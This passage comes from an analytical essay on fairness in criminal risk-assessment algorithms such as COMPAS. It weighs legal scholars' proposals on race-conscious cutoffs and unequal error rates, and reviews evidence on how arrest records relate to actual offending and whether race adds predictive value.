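where the developer picks λ. At zero, the model ignores the difference between the groups, and as λ grows, the model accepts more prediction error in order to reduce that difference. The equalised odds model in the 2026 reanalysis of COMPAS data was an example of an adjusted model.

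Using group membership can sometimes make a tool fairer by making it more accurate. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, gives the example of unstable housing, which may predict new arrests better for white defendants than for Black ones. A model without race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, so it would penalise Black defendants for something that does little to predict their risk. Adding race lets the model count unstable housing against white defendants only. Yang and Dobbie, who worked with New York court data, also argue that leaving race out of an algorithm doesn't stop it from unfairly disadvantaging minorities. They want algorithms under which nobody's treatment depends on membership of a protected group, which is a different goal from equal error rates.

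Humerick (2020), then a law student at Columbia, makes the most direct proposal for sentencing in *Reprogramming Fairness*. He would make being Black a "plus factor" that lowers a defendant's risk score, as some American universities then treated race in admissions. The algorithm would give less weight to facts that correlate with race but are unrelated to the defendant's criminal activity, and developers could reduce the adjustment as bias in the justice system declined. Humerick calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate would have helped 384 people in ProPublica's data, about a tenth of the Black defendants. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against the kind of race-conscious admissions he used as a model.

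He also describes a milder measure, which the American Law Institute had considered for other reasons. Judges would give low scores more weight than high ones, because low scores are more often right. In the Broward data, 69% of low-risk labels were correct, compared with 61% of higher-risk labels. The measure requires no racial classification, but it would probably help Black defendants most, because they receive more of the high scores. For Black defendants alone, however, low-risk and higher-risk labels were correct almost equally often, at 65% and 63%.

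### Why unequal errors might be unfair

Humerick appeals to William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A tool that puts more harmless people in jail to catch a few more future offenders reverses that priority. COMPAS did this, and it harmed mainly Black defendants.

Hellman argues that Northpointe's measure is relevant to belief, because a judge can use it to decide how confident to be that someone with a given label will reoffend. Fairness is usually about how to treat people, and she thinks errors are more relevant to that. For example, a professor's mix of exam questions might measure women's knowledge more accurately than men's. The inaccuracy might give men better marks than they deserve, worse marks, or some of each, and whether the professor has treated them unfairly depends on which of these happened.

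How many false positives a public body should accept depends on what it does to the people it flags. An airport can search a thousand harmless passengers to find one terrorist, because a brief search does little harm compared with a bomb. A criminal court has to be far more careful about convicting someone. Hellman argues that an institution should strike the same balance between false positives and false negatives for every group, and proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. She objects that COMPAS appears to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen", because its ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

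She compares this to a jury that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict a white defendant but only a probability of guilt above one half to convict a Black one. She suggests that a required level of confidence and a required ratio of errors are two ways of expressing the same rule, so setting different ratios for two groups means judging them by different rules.

The hypothetical court shows why this doesn't follow. It applies a 50% cutoff to everybody, which means it always treats detaining one harmless person as being as bad as releasing one person who will be arrested again. Yet the ratio of error rates is 1 in group A and 0.07 in group B. The cutoff determines how the court treats a borderline case, but the ratio also depends on how many people in each group have risks far from the cutoff.

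Hellman accepts part of this objection. She writes that the ratio depends on whom the police arrest, and would be very different if they arrested the first 100 people they met in the street. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof of it. The data may be biased, for example, or the tool may compound an earlier injustice. This weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it supports investigating the tool, not automatically adjusting it until the ratios match.

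### How the spread of risk affects error rates

Even groups with equal base rates can have unequal errors under the same rule. Suppose every member of group C has a 30% risk, while half of group D has a 10% risk and half has a 50% risk. Both groups have a base rate of 30%. A court with a cutoff of 40% detains nobody in C, so its false positive rate there is zero. It detains the higher-risk half of D, which includes 36% of the group's harmless members. The rates differ because the court knows more about the members of D, not because it is stricter with them.

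Police can also change a group's error rate without changing how a court treats existing defendants. In the hypothetical court with a single cutoff, 170 of the 500 harmless defendants from A are in jail. If police arrested another 500 harmless members of A on trivial grounds, and the court gave them low scores and released them, the false positive rate would fall from 34% to 17%, even though the same 170 people would still be in jail and 500 more would have been arrested. A group that police already stop for minor matters may therefore have a misleadingly low false positive rate.

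For these reasons, a gap in error rates is weak evidence that a tool's designers or users have treated a group unfairly. Jailing harmless people still harms them, even if their group was not treated unfairly. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people in the higher-scoring group who never have the outcome "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". That remains true when the gap is mathematically unavoidable, because the theorem does not require courts to detain people based on their scores.

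### Equal risk and unequal treatment

Separate cutoffs treat people with the same estimated risk differently. When the hypothetical court uses 70% for A and 50% for B, it releases 350 members of A with a 60% risk and jails 100 members of B with the same risk. A defendant from B could fairly ask why he deserved jail and they did not. The victims of the 210 additional reoffenders would also have a complaint, and most of these victims would probably belong to A, since most violent crime happens within groups.

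If arrest data are biased, however, using a different score cutoff for each group can amount to using one cutoff for the actual risk of offending. In an earlier example, offences led to arrest 50% of the time in one group and 30% in another. A 10% chance of arrest in the first group and a 6% chance in the second both mean a 20% chance of offending, so a court would need both cutoffs to treat people with that risk equally. This is a good argument for using group membership, but for the purpose of judging the risk of offending accurately. The correct adjustment depends on how often offences lead to arrest in each group, and cutoffs that equalise errors about arrest would match it only by coincidence.

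Sex and age are a useful test of whether people want equal error rates for their own sake. Men usually have a higher base rate of offending than women, so an accurate tool with a single cutoff will tend to wrongly flag a larger share of the men who would not offend. Equalised odds would require a court either to release men at a level of risk for which it jailed women, or to jail more women. It would require the same leniency towards 20-year-olds compared with 60-year-olds. Few people who want equal error rates between races argue for such policies on sex or age.

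Hellman's account helps to explain the difference, because she gives the ratio most weight when a group was mistreated in the past. That would cover Black Americans and, in many countries, Indigenous people, but not men. On this view, though, the reason for the adjustment is the group's history, so anyone defending it needs to explain how that history bears on the decision about a particular defendant, which can't be inferred from the error rates.

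### Separate cutoffs without equal errors

*Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) supports separate cutoffs in some cases but rejects equal false positive rates as the reason for them. An official cannot know in advance who will turn out to be a false positive. The law already tolerates many false positives, since police can stop someone on reasonable suspicion alone. Equalising the rates can also harm the minority unnecessarily if the existing cutoff already serves it best. Huq's most important objection is that detaining true positives does damage too, since the children of a man in jail lose their father whether or not he would have committed a crime.

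Huq would ask whether a policy does the minority group more good than harm overall. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so Black Americans receive most of the benefit when police prevent violence against them. They also suffer harms that white Americans largely escape, such as the damage mass imprisonment does to families and a stronger public belief that Black people are criminals.

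A numerical example illustrates Huq's argument. If detaining someone does 1 unit of harm and preventing a minor offence does 5 units of good, detention is worthwhile when the risk of that offence exceeds 20%. If detention does another 0.5 units of harm to the community when the detainee is Black, the cutoff for Black defendants should be 30%. Preventing an offence as serious as murder might do 500 units of good, in which case the cutoffs would be 0.2% and 0.3%, only 0.1 percentage points apart. Huq therefore favours the same cutoff for everyone when the crime is seriously violent, and a higher cutoff for Black suspects when it is less serious.

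Unlike equalised odds, this approach gives the court no reason to jail more members of the lower-rate group just to make the figures match. It also answers the complaint about equal risk, because two people with the same risk are not in the same position if detaining one of them does more damage. But a defendant from the other group may reply that he is in jail because his community would suffer less from his absence, which has nothing to do with him. The approach also requires data on these wider harms, and Huq acknowledges that there is little of it and calls collecting it a massive task. He also thinks American courts would probably strike down separate racial cutoffs.

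### Responding to risk with support

Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that this effort to correct predictions addresses the wrong problem. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate prediction of arrest will assign them a higher risk, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. She compares prediction to a mirror and says the usual remedies either distort predictions or abandon them.

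Removing inputs that correlate with race distorts the predictions, and so does equalising the outputs. Mayson accepts that arrests probably give a distorted picture of offending, but the actual offending rates are generally unknown. A developer who adjusts the results to match a preferred picture therefore produces predictions that reflect neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. Abandoning algorithms doesn't solve the problem, because judges also predict from an unequal past, less precisely and in a way that is harder to inspect.

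She proposes two changes instead. First, courts should decide which risks matter, and should not predict a risk that the data can't fairly measure. A court that cares about serious violence but has only records of arrests for any offence has no basis for a prediction, and it shouldn't predict "any arrest" just because it has the data. Second, where the data do fairly represent serious crime, the state should respond to high risk with support whenever it can. Where a court would now set bail that a high-scoring defendant can't pay, he might instead get drug treatment, housing or help finding a job.

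If a high score leads to help, a harmless person who gets one by mistake receives help he didn't need, which wastes money but doesn't take months of his life. Chouldechova notes that some tools already work this way. American federal courts use one to plan supervision after a conviction, and a high score there can be a benefit. In such a system, the complaint about COMPAS would be reversed. Among defendants who were later arrested again, COMPAS labelled white defendants low-risk more often than Black defendants, so white defendants would more often miss help they could have used.

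The proposal depends on whether the support actually helps defendants. Supervision that requires weekly appointments and drug tests, with jail for anyone who misses one, is still a form of restraint, and a false positive would again harm the defendant. Support also has to reduce crime enough, and soon enough, to replace detention. That is most doubtful for the few defendants who seem likely to commit serious violence within weeks. A court would still need a cutoff for them, and would have to decide whether to use the same one for everyone.

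## How closely recorded group differences match actual offending

How well arrest figures reflect real differences between groups depends on the offence. In the United States, the racial make-up of people arrested for serious violence is close to that of the attackers victims describe. Racial differences in drug arrests, however, bear little resemblance to differences in self-reported drug use.

### What researchers can compare arrests with

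Researchers check arrest data against several other sources, all of which have gaps. The National Crime Victimization Survey is the most useful for violence. Interviewers ask people aged 12 or over in a large sample of American households about crimes against them, including those they never reported. Victims of violence describe the offender's apparent race, sex and age. They can be wrong, although in 2018 they knew or had previously seen at least some of the offenders in two-thirds of violent incidents. The survey can't cover murder or drug dealing, and it helps little with burglary because victims rarely see the burglar.

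Police incident reports often describe the offender even when there is no arrest, so researchers can calculate how often known offences lead to an arrest. Incident reports leave out unreported crimes. Homicide records miss few killings, but they include the killer's race only if a witness saw the killer or police identified a suspect.

For offences without a victim, researchers depend on what people admit. *The Great Decoupling* (Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler, 2019) reviews studies in which people reported about 80% of the arrests in their official records. No such record exists for checking the offences people admit to, and findings differ on whether Black respondents leave out more than white respondents do.

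### Violent crime

Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, a brief for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, compared the victim survey with FBI arrest figures for violence short of murder. The white, Black, American Indian and Asian categories exclude Hispanic people:

| Group | Share of US residents | Share of offenders victims described | Share of offenders in incidents reported to police | Share of people arrested |
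|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.4% | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Black | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Asian | 5.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Relative to each group's share of the population, victims described Black offenders 2.7 times as often as white offenders. The ratio was 3.5 both in the incidents that victims reported to police and among people arrested. Most of the gap in arrests was therefore already present in victims' accounts, and the rest seems to have arisen when people decided whether to call the police. People may report Black offenders more readily, or the incidents involving Black offenders may have been more serious on average. These ratios are approximate because they come from a sample.

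For rape, robbery and aggravated assault combined, Black people made up 36% of the offenders whom victims described and 36% of arrests. Beck concludes that police arrested Black and white people in proportion to their involvement in these crimes.

The gap varies greatly between offences. Relative to population size, victims in the survey described Black offenders about 8 times as often as white offenders in robberies and 3.7 times as often in aggravated assaults. The ratio was 1.9 for sexual assaults and for simple assaults, which involve no weapon or serious injury. A single group rate for "violence" averages these figures. The survey also counts an offender once for each incident, so someone who commits five robberies counts five times. It therefore can't show what share of each group commits robbery, and a few frequent robbers could account for much of the difference.

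More recent data show a similar pattern. Figures in *Violent Victimization by Race or Hispanic Origin, 2008–2021* (Thompson and Tapp, 2024) imply that Black offenders were involved in about 26% of the violent incidents from 2017 to 2021 in which the victim could describe the offender's race. Even if none of the unidentified offenders was Black, the share would be about 22%, still well above the Black share of the population. The survey began testing a new questionnaire alongside the old one in January 2024, so comparisons with later years will need care (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*).

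The survey is a weaker check on other groups. Hispanic people made up 21% of arrests for serious violence but only 12% of the offenders in serious incidents that victims reported to police. This may be because police arrest Hispanic people too often, or because victims don't recognise some offenders as Hispanic. In about a tenth of incidents, victims couldn't tell whether the offender was Hispanic. Nationality is even harder to check this way, because victims can't see it.

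The survey has few cases involving Indigenous Americans, and the official records on them are fragmented. The National Academies' review *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) notes that tribal, federal and state governments may each have jurisdiction over the same person. These governments also define and count Native people differently, so rates from different sets of records may not be comparable.

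### How often a known violent offence leads to arrest

Beck's comparison can't show whether police are equally likely to arrest a Black offender and a white offender after similar reports. The 16-state study by Fogliato and colleagues can. It covers about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each had one victim and one offender, and police had recorded both as Black or white. The first two columns of figures show how often an incident led to an arrest, and the last shows the average gap within a state:

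| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within a state (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 |

Arrest rates for murder and rape are similar for Black and white offenders. Much of the gap in arrest rates for robbery and assault comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville, and within each area the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. As a result, the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

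The researchers offer two explanations, police neglect of Black victims and distrust of the police, but the data can't settle which is right because they don't record whether witnesses cooperated. Police forces dealing with a larger share of Black offenders had about as many officers per incident as other forces, so any neglect would have to be in how officers use their time. White offenders' higher chance of arrest was smaller, or even reversed, when the victim was Black, which gives some support to the neglect explanation.

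The researchers also adjusted for weapons, injuries, time of day and other circumstances. The estimated effect of the offender's race changed size and sometimes direction depending on which incidents they included, so they drew no conclusion about whether race itself causes arrests. The data are also limited because the FBI's system leaves out some complaints that police judged unfounded, some of the arrests may have been of the wrong person, and the white category includes most Hispanic people.

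These results are compatible with Beck's. If police solve fewer robberies by Black offenders, the Black share of arrests for serious violence should be lower than the Black share of offenders reported by victims. It was lower (36% compared with 43%), although the difference could be due to chance. Neither study supports the idea that biased arrests created the racial gap in recorded serious violence.

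The racial gap in homicide is the hardest to attribute to biased arrests. According to the National Academies, Black Americans made up 59% of arrests for murder and attempted murder in 1979. Arrests can be wrong, but a murder victim's race is recorded even if police never find the killer, and for decades about half of American murder victims have been Black. In at least four-fifths of the murders in Fogliato and colleagues' data, the killer and victim were the same race, so a large share of the killers must have been Black too.

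### Drug offences

Police usually hear about robberies from victims, but they find most drug offences themselves, so the number of drug arrests depends on where they look and whom they search. Weaver and colleagues cite estimates by Bobo and Thompson (2010) that Black Americans were just under 15% of drug users but 33% of people arrested for drug offences and 46% of those convicted. Per drug user, police made about 2.8 times as many drug arrests of Black Americans as of everyone else.

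Part of the reason is how people buy drugs. Studies have found that people who buy crack cocaine, or who buy from strangers in public, are more likely to be arrested. In Seattle, Katherine Beckett and colleagues traced the high Black share of drug arrests to a police focus on crack and outdoor markets. Even if police were responding to visible crime and residents' complaints, as a defender of the arrest figures could say, the figures would still partly reflect how visible drug offences are rather than how many people commit them. In one national sample, Black and Latino respondents were less likely than others to report drug offending but more likely to report an arrest for selling drugs.

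A group can also look more law-abiding than it is because police leave it alone. In Amherst, a wealthy and largely white suburb of Buffalo, the sociologist Simon Singer found that as many as 64% of the young people he studied had done something police could have arrested them for. Police had picked up 22%, and only a tenth of those went on to face a formal judgment. A model trained on Amherst's records would underestimate how often its teenagers break the law.

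Governments can also create recorded group differences by choosing what to prohibit. In the late 1800s and early 1900s, the US Bureau of Indian Affairs criminalised traditional religious and cultural practices on reservations. The National Academies point out that this made Native people offenders without any change in their behaviour.

### Traffic and street stops

Traffic stops vary in how much they depend on an officer's suspicion. According to Weaver and colleagues' summary of *Pulled Over*, Charles Epp and colleagues distinguish road safety stops from investigatory stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation as a pretext to check somebody out. Safety stops affected Black and white drivers fairly equally, but the racial gap in investigatory stops was large. Records of speeding offences may therefore reflect how people drive reasonably well, while what officers found during pretext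 stops mainly shows whom they chose to stop.

New York's stop-and-frisk programme produced similar evidence. Black people made up 51% of stops and 26% of the city's population, and Latino people made up 33% of stops and 24% of the population. Andrew Gelman and colleagues found a gap in stop rates even after accounting for each group's involvement in crime. Stops of Black and Latino people were also less likely to lead to an arrest than stops of white people, which suggests that officers stopped Black and Latino people on weaker grounds.

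Police records leave out everyone whom officers saw but did not stop, which seriously weakens comparisons of this kind. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how this omission can hide discrimination. Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians, and 100 in each group behave threateningly. The officers stop all 200 and use force against 50 from each group. They also stop 300 harmless Black pedestrians and use force against 30. The records will show force in 50% of stops of white people (50 of 100) but only 20% of stops of Black people (80 of 400). An analyst might conclude that police treat white people more harshly, although the two groups behaved identically and officers used force against 30 more Black pedestrians.

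Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to police stops in New York from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored bias in the stops implied that 10% of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory. Correcting for that bias raised the estimate to 39%. The correction depends on the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white, which the records don't show. Based on earlier research, they estimated that share at about a third.

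Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later reported in *Corrigendum* (2026) that they had mistakenly used 35% instead of 32% for Black civilians. Fixing the error changed the estimates slightly but not the conclusions. Their method takes as given which neighbourhoods police patrol, so it leaves out any discrimination in sending more officers to some areas than others.

Risk scores have this problem too whenever their training data include arrests that began with a stop. Suppose two men are carrying drugs and an officer searches only one of them. The data will include only the searched man's offence, and no adjustment for recorded facts about the stop can recover the other man's.

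### Arrest and offending in two generations

Weaver and colleagues asked whether the link between offending and arrest has weakened over time. They used two national surveys that interviewed young Americans, mostly aged 18 to 23, in 1980 and 2002. Respondents said whether they had ever been arrested and which offences they had committed in the past year. The share who admitted an offence other than drug use fell from 52% in 1980 to 15% in 2002, while the share who had ever been arrested rose from 10% to 25%. Among those who had been arrested, the share who reported no property or violent crime rose from 18% to 70%.

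The 70% figure does not show that most arrests were of innocent people, because it includes people whose only offence involved drugs. It also compares arrests at any age with offences in a single year, so it would include a woman whose only arrest was for shoplifting at 16. Weaver and colleagues addressed this time mismatch by counting only arrests in the past year, and found similar results. They also used an index of offences that covered hard drugs and dealing.

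Falling crime also affects the figure. In a 2021 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Jonathan Simon asked what part it might have played. Based on the survey's numbers, that part appears to have been large. In 1980, about 16% of people who admitted an offence had been arrested, compared with about 4% of those who admitted none. If those chances had stayed the same while the share admitting an offence fell from 52% to 15%, people who admitted no offence would have made up about 57% of those arrested.

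The chance of arrest among people who reported similar offending is better evidence. Between the 1980 and 2002 interviews, it rose from about 4% to 21% among those who admitted no offence, and from about 16% to 50% among those who admitted one. Part of the increase could come from a change in wording, since interviewers asked in 1980 whether respondents had been booked or charged, and in 2002 whether police had arrested them or taken them into custody. But the findings held when Weaver and colleagues used a stricter definition that required a charge.

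A racial gap in the chance of arrest also appeared between the two surveys. In 1980, Black and white respondents who scored 3 on the offence index had the same chance of an arrest, about 25%. By 2002, the chance at that score was about 80% for Black respondents and 60% for white respondents. If Black respondents concealed more of their offences than white respondents did, the true gap would be smaller. But concealment could explain why the gap appeared only if Black respondents concealed much more, relative to white respondents, in 2002 than in 1980.

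Using the later survey, Brame, Bushway and colleagues (2014) found that about 49% of Black men and 38% of white men had been arrested by age 23, but they found no important racial difference among women. An official who applied the overall racial difference to a young Black woman would therefore attribute to her a gap found only among men.

### The claim that there is no evidence of higher Black offending

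Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute much of the racial gap in COMPAS scores to biased arrests. They write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes "at a significantly higher rate than others". Their reason, given in a footnote, is that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes.

For violence, recorded racial differences reflect real differences in offending, not only differences in arrests. Neither the victim survey nor the count of murder victims depends on arrests, and the survey includes crimes that police never heard about. The survey's figures would be misleading only if victims misidentified offenders' race on a large scale, which is unlikely because they so often know the attacker. The National Academies, which are highly critical of racial inequality in policing and punishment, also report strong evidence of large racial differences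 in serious offending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's claim is better supported if "crimes" means all offences. No source measures every kind of crime, and most arrests are for offences that the victim survey covers barely or not at all. Drug arrests give a badly distorted picture of who commits drug offences. In the 2002 interviews, white men were more likely than Black men to report an offence but no arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are therefore right to object to treating a gap in arrests for any offence as a gap in criminality, though their general statement goes too far.

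The violence figures describe incidents in the whole population, and most people in every group commit no violent crime in a given year. The figures don't show why the rates differ, or that a Black defendant is more dangerous than a white defendant with a similar record, which is the comparison a bail judge needs.

### Poverty, neighbourhood and change over time

The most consistent evidence about causes concerns where people live. The National Academies' review finds that violence, police stops, calls for help and arrests are all concentrated in racially segregated neighbourhoods with high poverty. A national comparison by race therefore partly compares people living in very different conditions. This evidence is mostly correlational. Poverty may lead to crime, crime may drive away employers and better-off residents, and police may record more of what happens in places they patrol heavily.

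Beck cites an earlier government report covering 2008 to 2012, which found no statistically significant difference in violent victimisation between Black and white Americans at the same level of poverty. I would treat this as weak evidence that poverty also explains the difference in offending. It bears on offending because much violence is between people of the same race, but groups with similar rates of victimisation can evidently have different rates of offending. Thompson and Tapp's figures for 2017 to 2021 show almost equal rates of violent victimisation for the two groups without any adjustment for poverty, although Black people suffered more robberies.

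Changes over time are more informative. *Geography of Crime (2021)* compares American cities over four decades and finds that violent crime fell most in those that began with more poverty and larger Black populations. Both now predict a city's crime less well than they once did, although poorer cities and those with larger Black populations still have more police per resident. City averages don't show who committed the crimes or why crime fell. But residents' fixed traits can't easily explain a gap between cities that narrowed this much within a few decades.

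The recorded difference between men and women has also changed. Women made up roughly 10% of adults arrested for violent crime in the 1980s and 21% in 2024, according to *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025), a study by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. The study gives changes in enforcement and a steeper fall in arrests of men as likely reasons. A model that uses sex as a predictor therefore needs recent data, even though many people regard sex as a stable predictor.

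### Which outcomes are safer to predict

Records are most likely to reflect real differences between groups when victims usually report the offence and police have little choice about pursuing it. Murder meets these conditions best, but it is so rare that nearly everyone a model flagged as a future murderer would never kill anyone. Arrests for robbery and aggravated assault are the most defensible practical measure. Developers would still need to check them place by place, because a model trained on data from all of Tennessee could underestimate offending in Memphis, where the arrest rate is low.

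Even for violence, arrests show the make-up of a group of offenders much better than they identify individual offenders. The criminologist Delbert Elliott estimated that people are arrested for only about 2% of the serious violent offences they admit to. He also found that the people with the worst arrest records were mostly not the ones who reported the worst offending. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a model trained on arrests is especially unreliable for sex offenders.

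Burglary and theft are harder to judge. Victims report many of these crimes but seldom see the offender, so researchers have little to compare the arrests with. Arrests for drug offences, minor traffic violations and public disorder are the least suitable outcomes for a model to predict, because they depend heavily on where police go and whom they stop. Their rates can also change quickly. The drug arrest rate in 2024 was about half the 2019 rate, so a model trained on the earlier figures would greatly overestimate the chance of such an arrest.

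Many risk tools predict a new arrest for any offence, whether minor or serious. Of the 7.5 million arrests in the United States in 2024, only about 6% were for murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. This supports Mayson's argument that courts worried about serious violence should not predict arrests of every kind. The racial gap in overall arrest rates can also change within a few years. Between 2020 and 2024, the arrest rate rose by 12% for Black adults and fell by 10% for white adults, which raised the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate by almost a quarter.

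## Whether group membership adds anything once a person's own record is known

A judge setting bail has the defendant's file, which normally lists the current charge, previous arrests and age. A racial gap in national robbery figures matters to that judge only if race still changes the risk estimate for someone with that file. American studies mostly find that race changes the estimate very little, and not always in the same direction. Sex and age usually change it more.

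### How a record can screen off group membership

Suppose that police rearrest 60% of defendants who have previous arrests and 20% of those who have none, and that these rates are the same in groups A and B. Half of A's defendants have previous arrests, compared with a quarter of B's. The overall rates are then

- group A: 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 20% = 40%
- group B: 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

Someone who knows only a defendant's group should estimate the risk at 40% for a member of A and 30% for a member of B. After reading the file, they should change the estimate to 60% if the defendant has previous arrests and 20% if not, whichever group the defendant belongs to. A member of A with no previous arrests therefore has half the risk that the group's rate suggests.

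In this case the record screens off group membership. In symbols,

P(Y | R, G) = P(Y | R)

where Y is a new arrest, R is the record and G is the group. The principle of total evidence doesn't require the judge to use G here, because G is no longer relevant.

In practice, a person's record may not capture everything that group membership indicates about risk. If the file showed only whether a defendant had ever been arrested before, one arrest and twelve would look the same. Among defendants with a prior arrest, members of A might have longer records than members of B, and group membership would then still help the judge estimate risk. It would help less if the file were more detailed.

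### Tests that add race to a model

The most direct test is to fit the same model twice, with and without race, and compare the mistakes. Rudin and colleagues did this with the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute. Their models used age, age at first arrest, criminal history and the current offence to predict a new charge within two years. The table gives the share of defendants for whom each model predicted the wrong outcome:

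| Method | Any charge, without race | Any charge, with race | Violent charge, without race | Violent charge, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33.0% | 32.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Random forest | 32.1% | 31.8% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Boosted trees | 31.2% | 30.9% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Support vector machine | 29.8% | 31.3% | 16.0% | 16.0% |

Adding race to the logistic regression prevented 2 mistakes per 1,000 defendants. The support vector machine, which looks for a boundary between people with and without the outcome, made 15 more mistakes per 1,000 when race was added.

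In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) ran a larger test on 33,796 people who left prison in 15 states in 1994. They predicted arrests over the next three years from 48 yes-or-no facts, then added three more for whether the person was white, Black or Hispanic. One of their methods was the lasso, a form of logistic regression that drops inputs contributing little. Given one person who had a new arrest and one who didn't, the lasso scored the first higher about 72% of the time without race and 73% with it. The gains were about as small for specific crimes, including drug offences and several kinds of violence. The largest gain for any method was under 4%, for a decision-tree model of drug arrests that performed poorly with or without race.

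A person's own history made far more difference in the same data. About 59% of people in the study were arrested again, compared with 83% of those who left prison aged 18 to 24 with at least five previous arrests, and 21% of those who met none of the 14 conditions in Zeng and colleagues' list of risk rules.

The Broward test counted wrong predictions, so it could have missed a real difference between groups. Suppose that the rearrest rate among defendants with previous arrests is 65% in group A and 55% in group B, and that among those without it is 25% in A and 15% in B. The rate is then ten percentage points higher in A whether or not a defendant has previous arrests. But a model that predicts an arrest whenever the probability exceeds 50% will make the same predictions with or without the group, so its error rate won't change. The comparison of pairs is more sensitive. If the groups are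 equally large and half of A and a quarter of B have previous arrests, adding the group raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 72% to 75%. The study of released prisoners used this measure and still found a gain of only about one point, so it is better evidence that race adds little.

Once a model includes age and criminal record, most other facts about a person also improve its predictions only slightly, and race seems to be one of them. For example, federal probation officers who use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment rate 15 items that don't count towards the score. Adding those items to the formula would barely improve its predictions, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018).

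### Whether a score means the same thing in each group

Another test is calibration, meaning whether Black and white people with the same score have new arrests equally often. If they do, race adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) applied this test to the federal tool, using 34,794 Black and white offenders under supervision, and found that a given score meant essentially the same probability of a new arrest in both groups. Marquette University Law School reports that, in this study, police rearrested 11% of the people whom the tool rated low risk and 64% of those it rated high risk. Among Black offenders rated low risk, the figure was 12%.

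Black offenders scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average than white offenders. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black offender would outscore a randomly chosen white offender about 60% of the time. Skeem and Lowenkamp attribute 66% of the difference in average scores to criminal history. The federal data therefore look much like the example with groups A and B, in which the averages differ but the same record means the same risk. Lowenkamp worked for the office that developed the tool, so confirmation from outside researchers would be valuable.

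Other tools have done worse. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, studied the Public Safety Assessment in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and in Kentucky. She grouped its six-point scale for new arrests into three levels and calculated how many released defendants at each level had a new arrest:

| Defendants | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County, white | 8.6% | 16.1% | 23.5% |
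| Cook County, Black | 14.2% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| Kentucky, white | 6.2% | 13.0% | 21.7% |
| Kentucky, Black | 5.3% | 11.9% | 21.0% |

At the same risk level, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.48 times those of white defendants in Cook County, but 0.90 times in Kentucky. Raising Black defendants' scores in Kentucky based on the Cook County data would make those scores less accurate.

Adding race to the risk level hardly improved the overall predictions in either place. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, it raised the result from 0.021 to 0.026 in Cook County and left it at 0.049 in Kentucky. The Cook County figures also show that the risk levels themselves predicted poorly there. A weak summary of a person's record leaves more for race to predict, so the 1.48 may partly reflect what the tool omits.

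The Kentucky result helps to interpret a finding that seems to favour using race. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) cites a 2018 validation study by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, in which adding race would have improved the tool's predictions in Kentucky. Hamilton took her Kentucky figures from DeMichele's research. But with 161,330 defendants, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The direction of the correction also depended on the outcome, even within one state. For new arrests, it would lower Black defendants' scores, but Faddoul and colleagues report that the tool tended to underestimate how often Black defendants rated low risk failed to appear in court.

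The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, also seems to overstate some groups' risk. Sipes, in *Risk Assessment Still Has Issues Regarding Race Disparities*, quotes a review that found it overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners. Where a tool makes this error, a model that used race would give the minority groups lower scores, which people overlook when they assume that using race must count against Black defendants.

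Some of the differences between groups at the same risk level may arise because each level covers a broad range of risk. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, describe a similar problem in lending. A hypothetical bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay and 64% in the other. The bank applies the same standard to both groups, but borrowers in the first group tend to be further above it.

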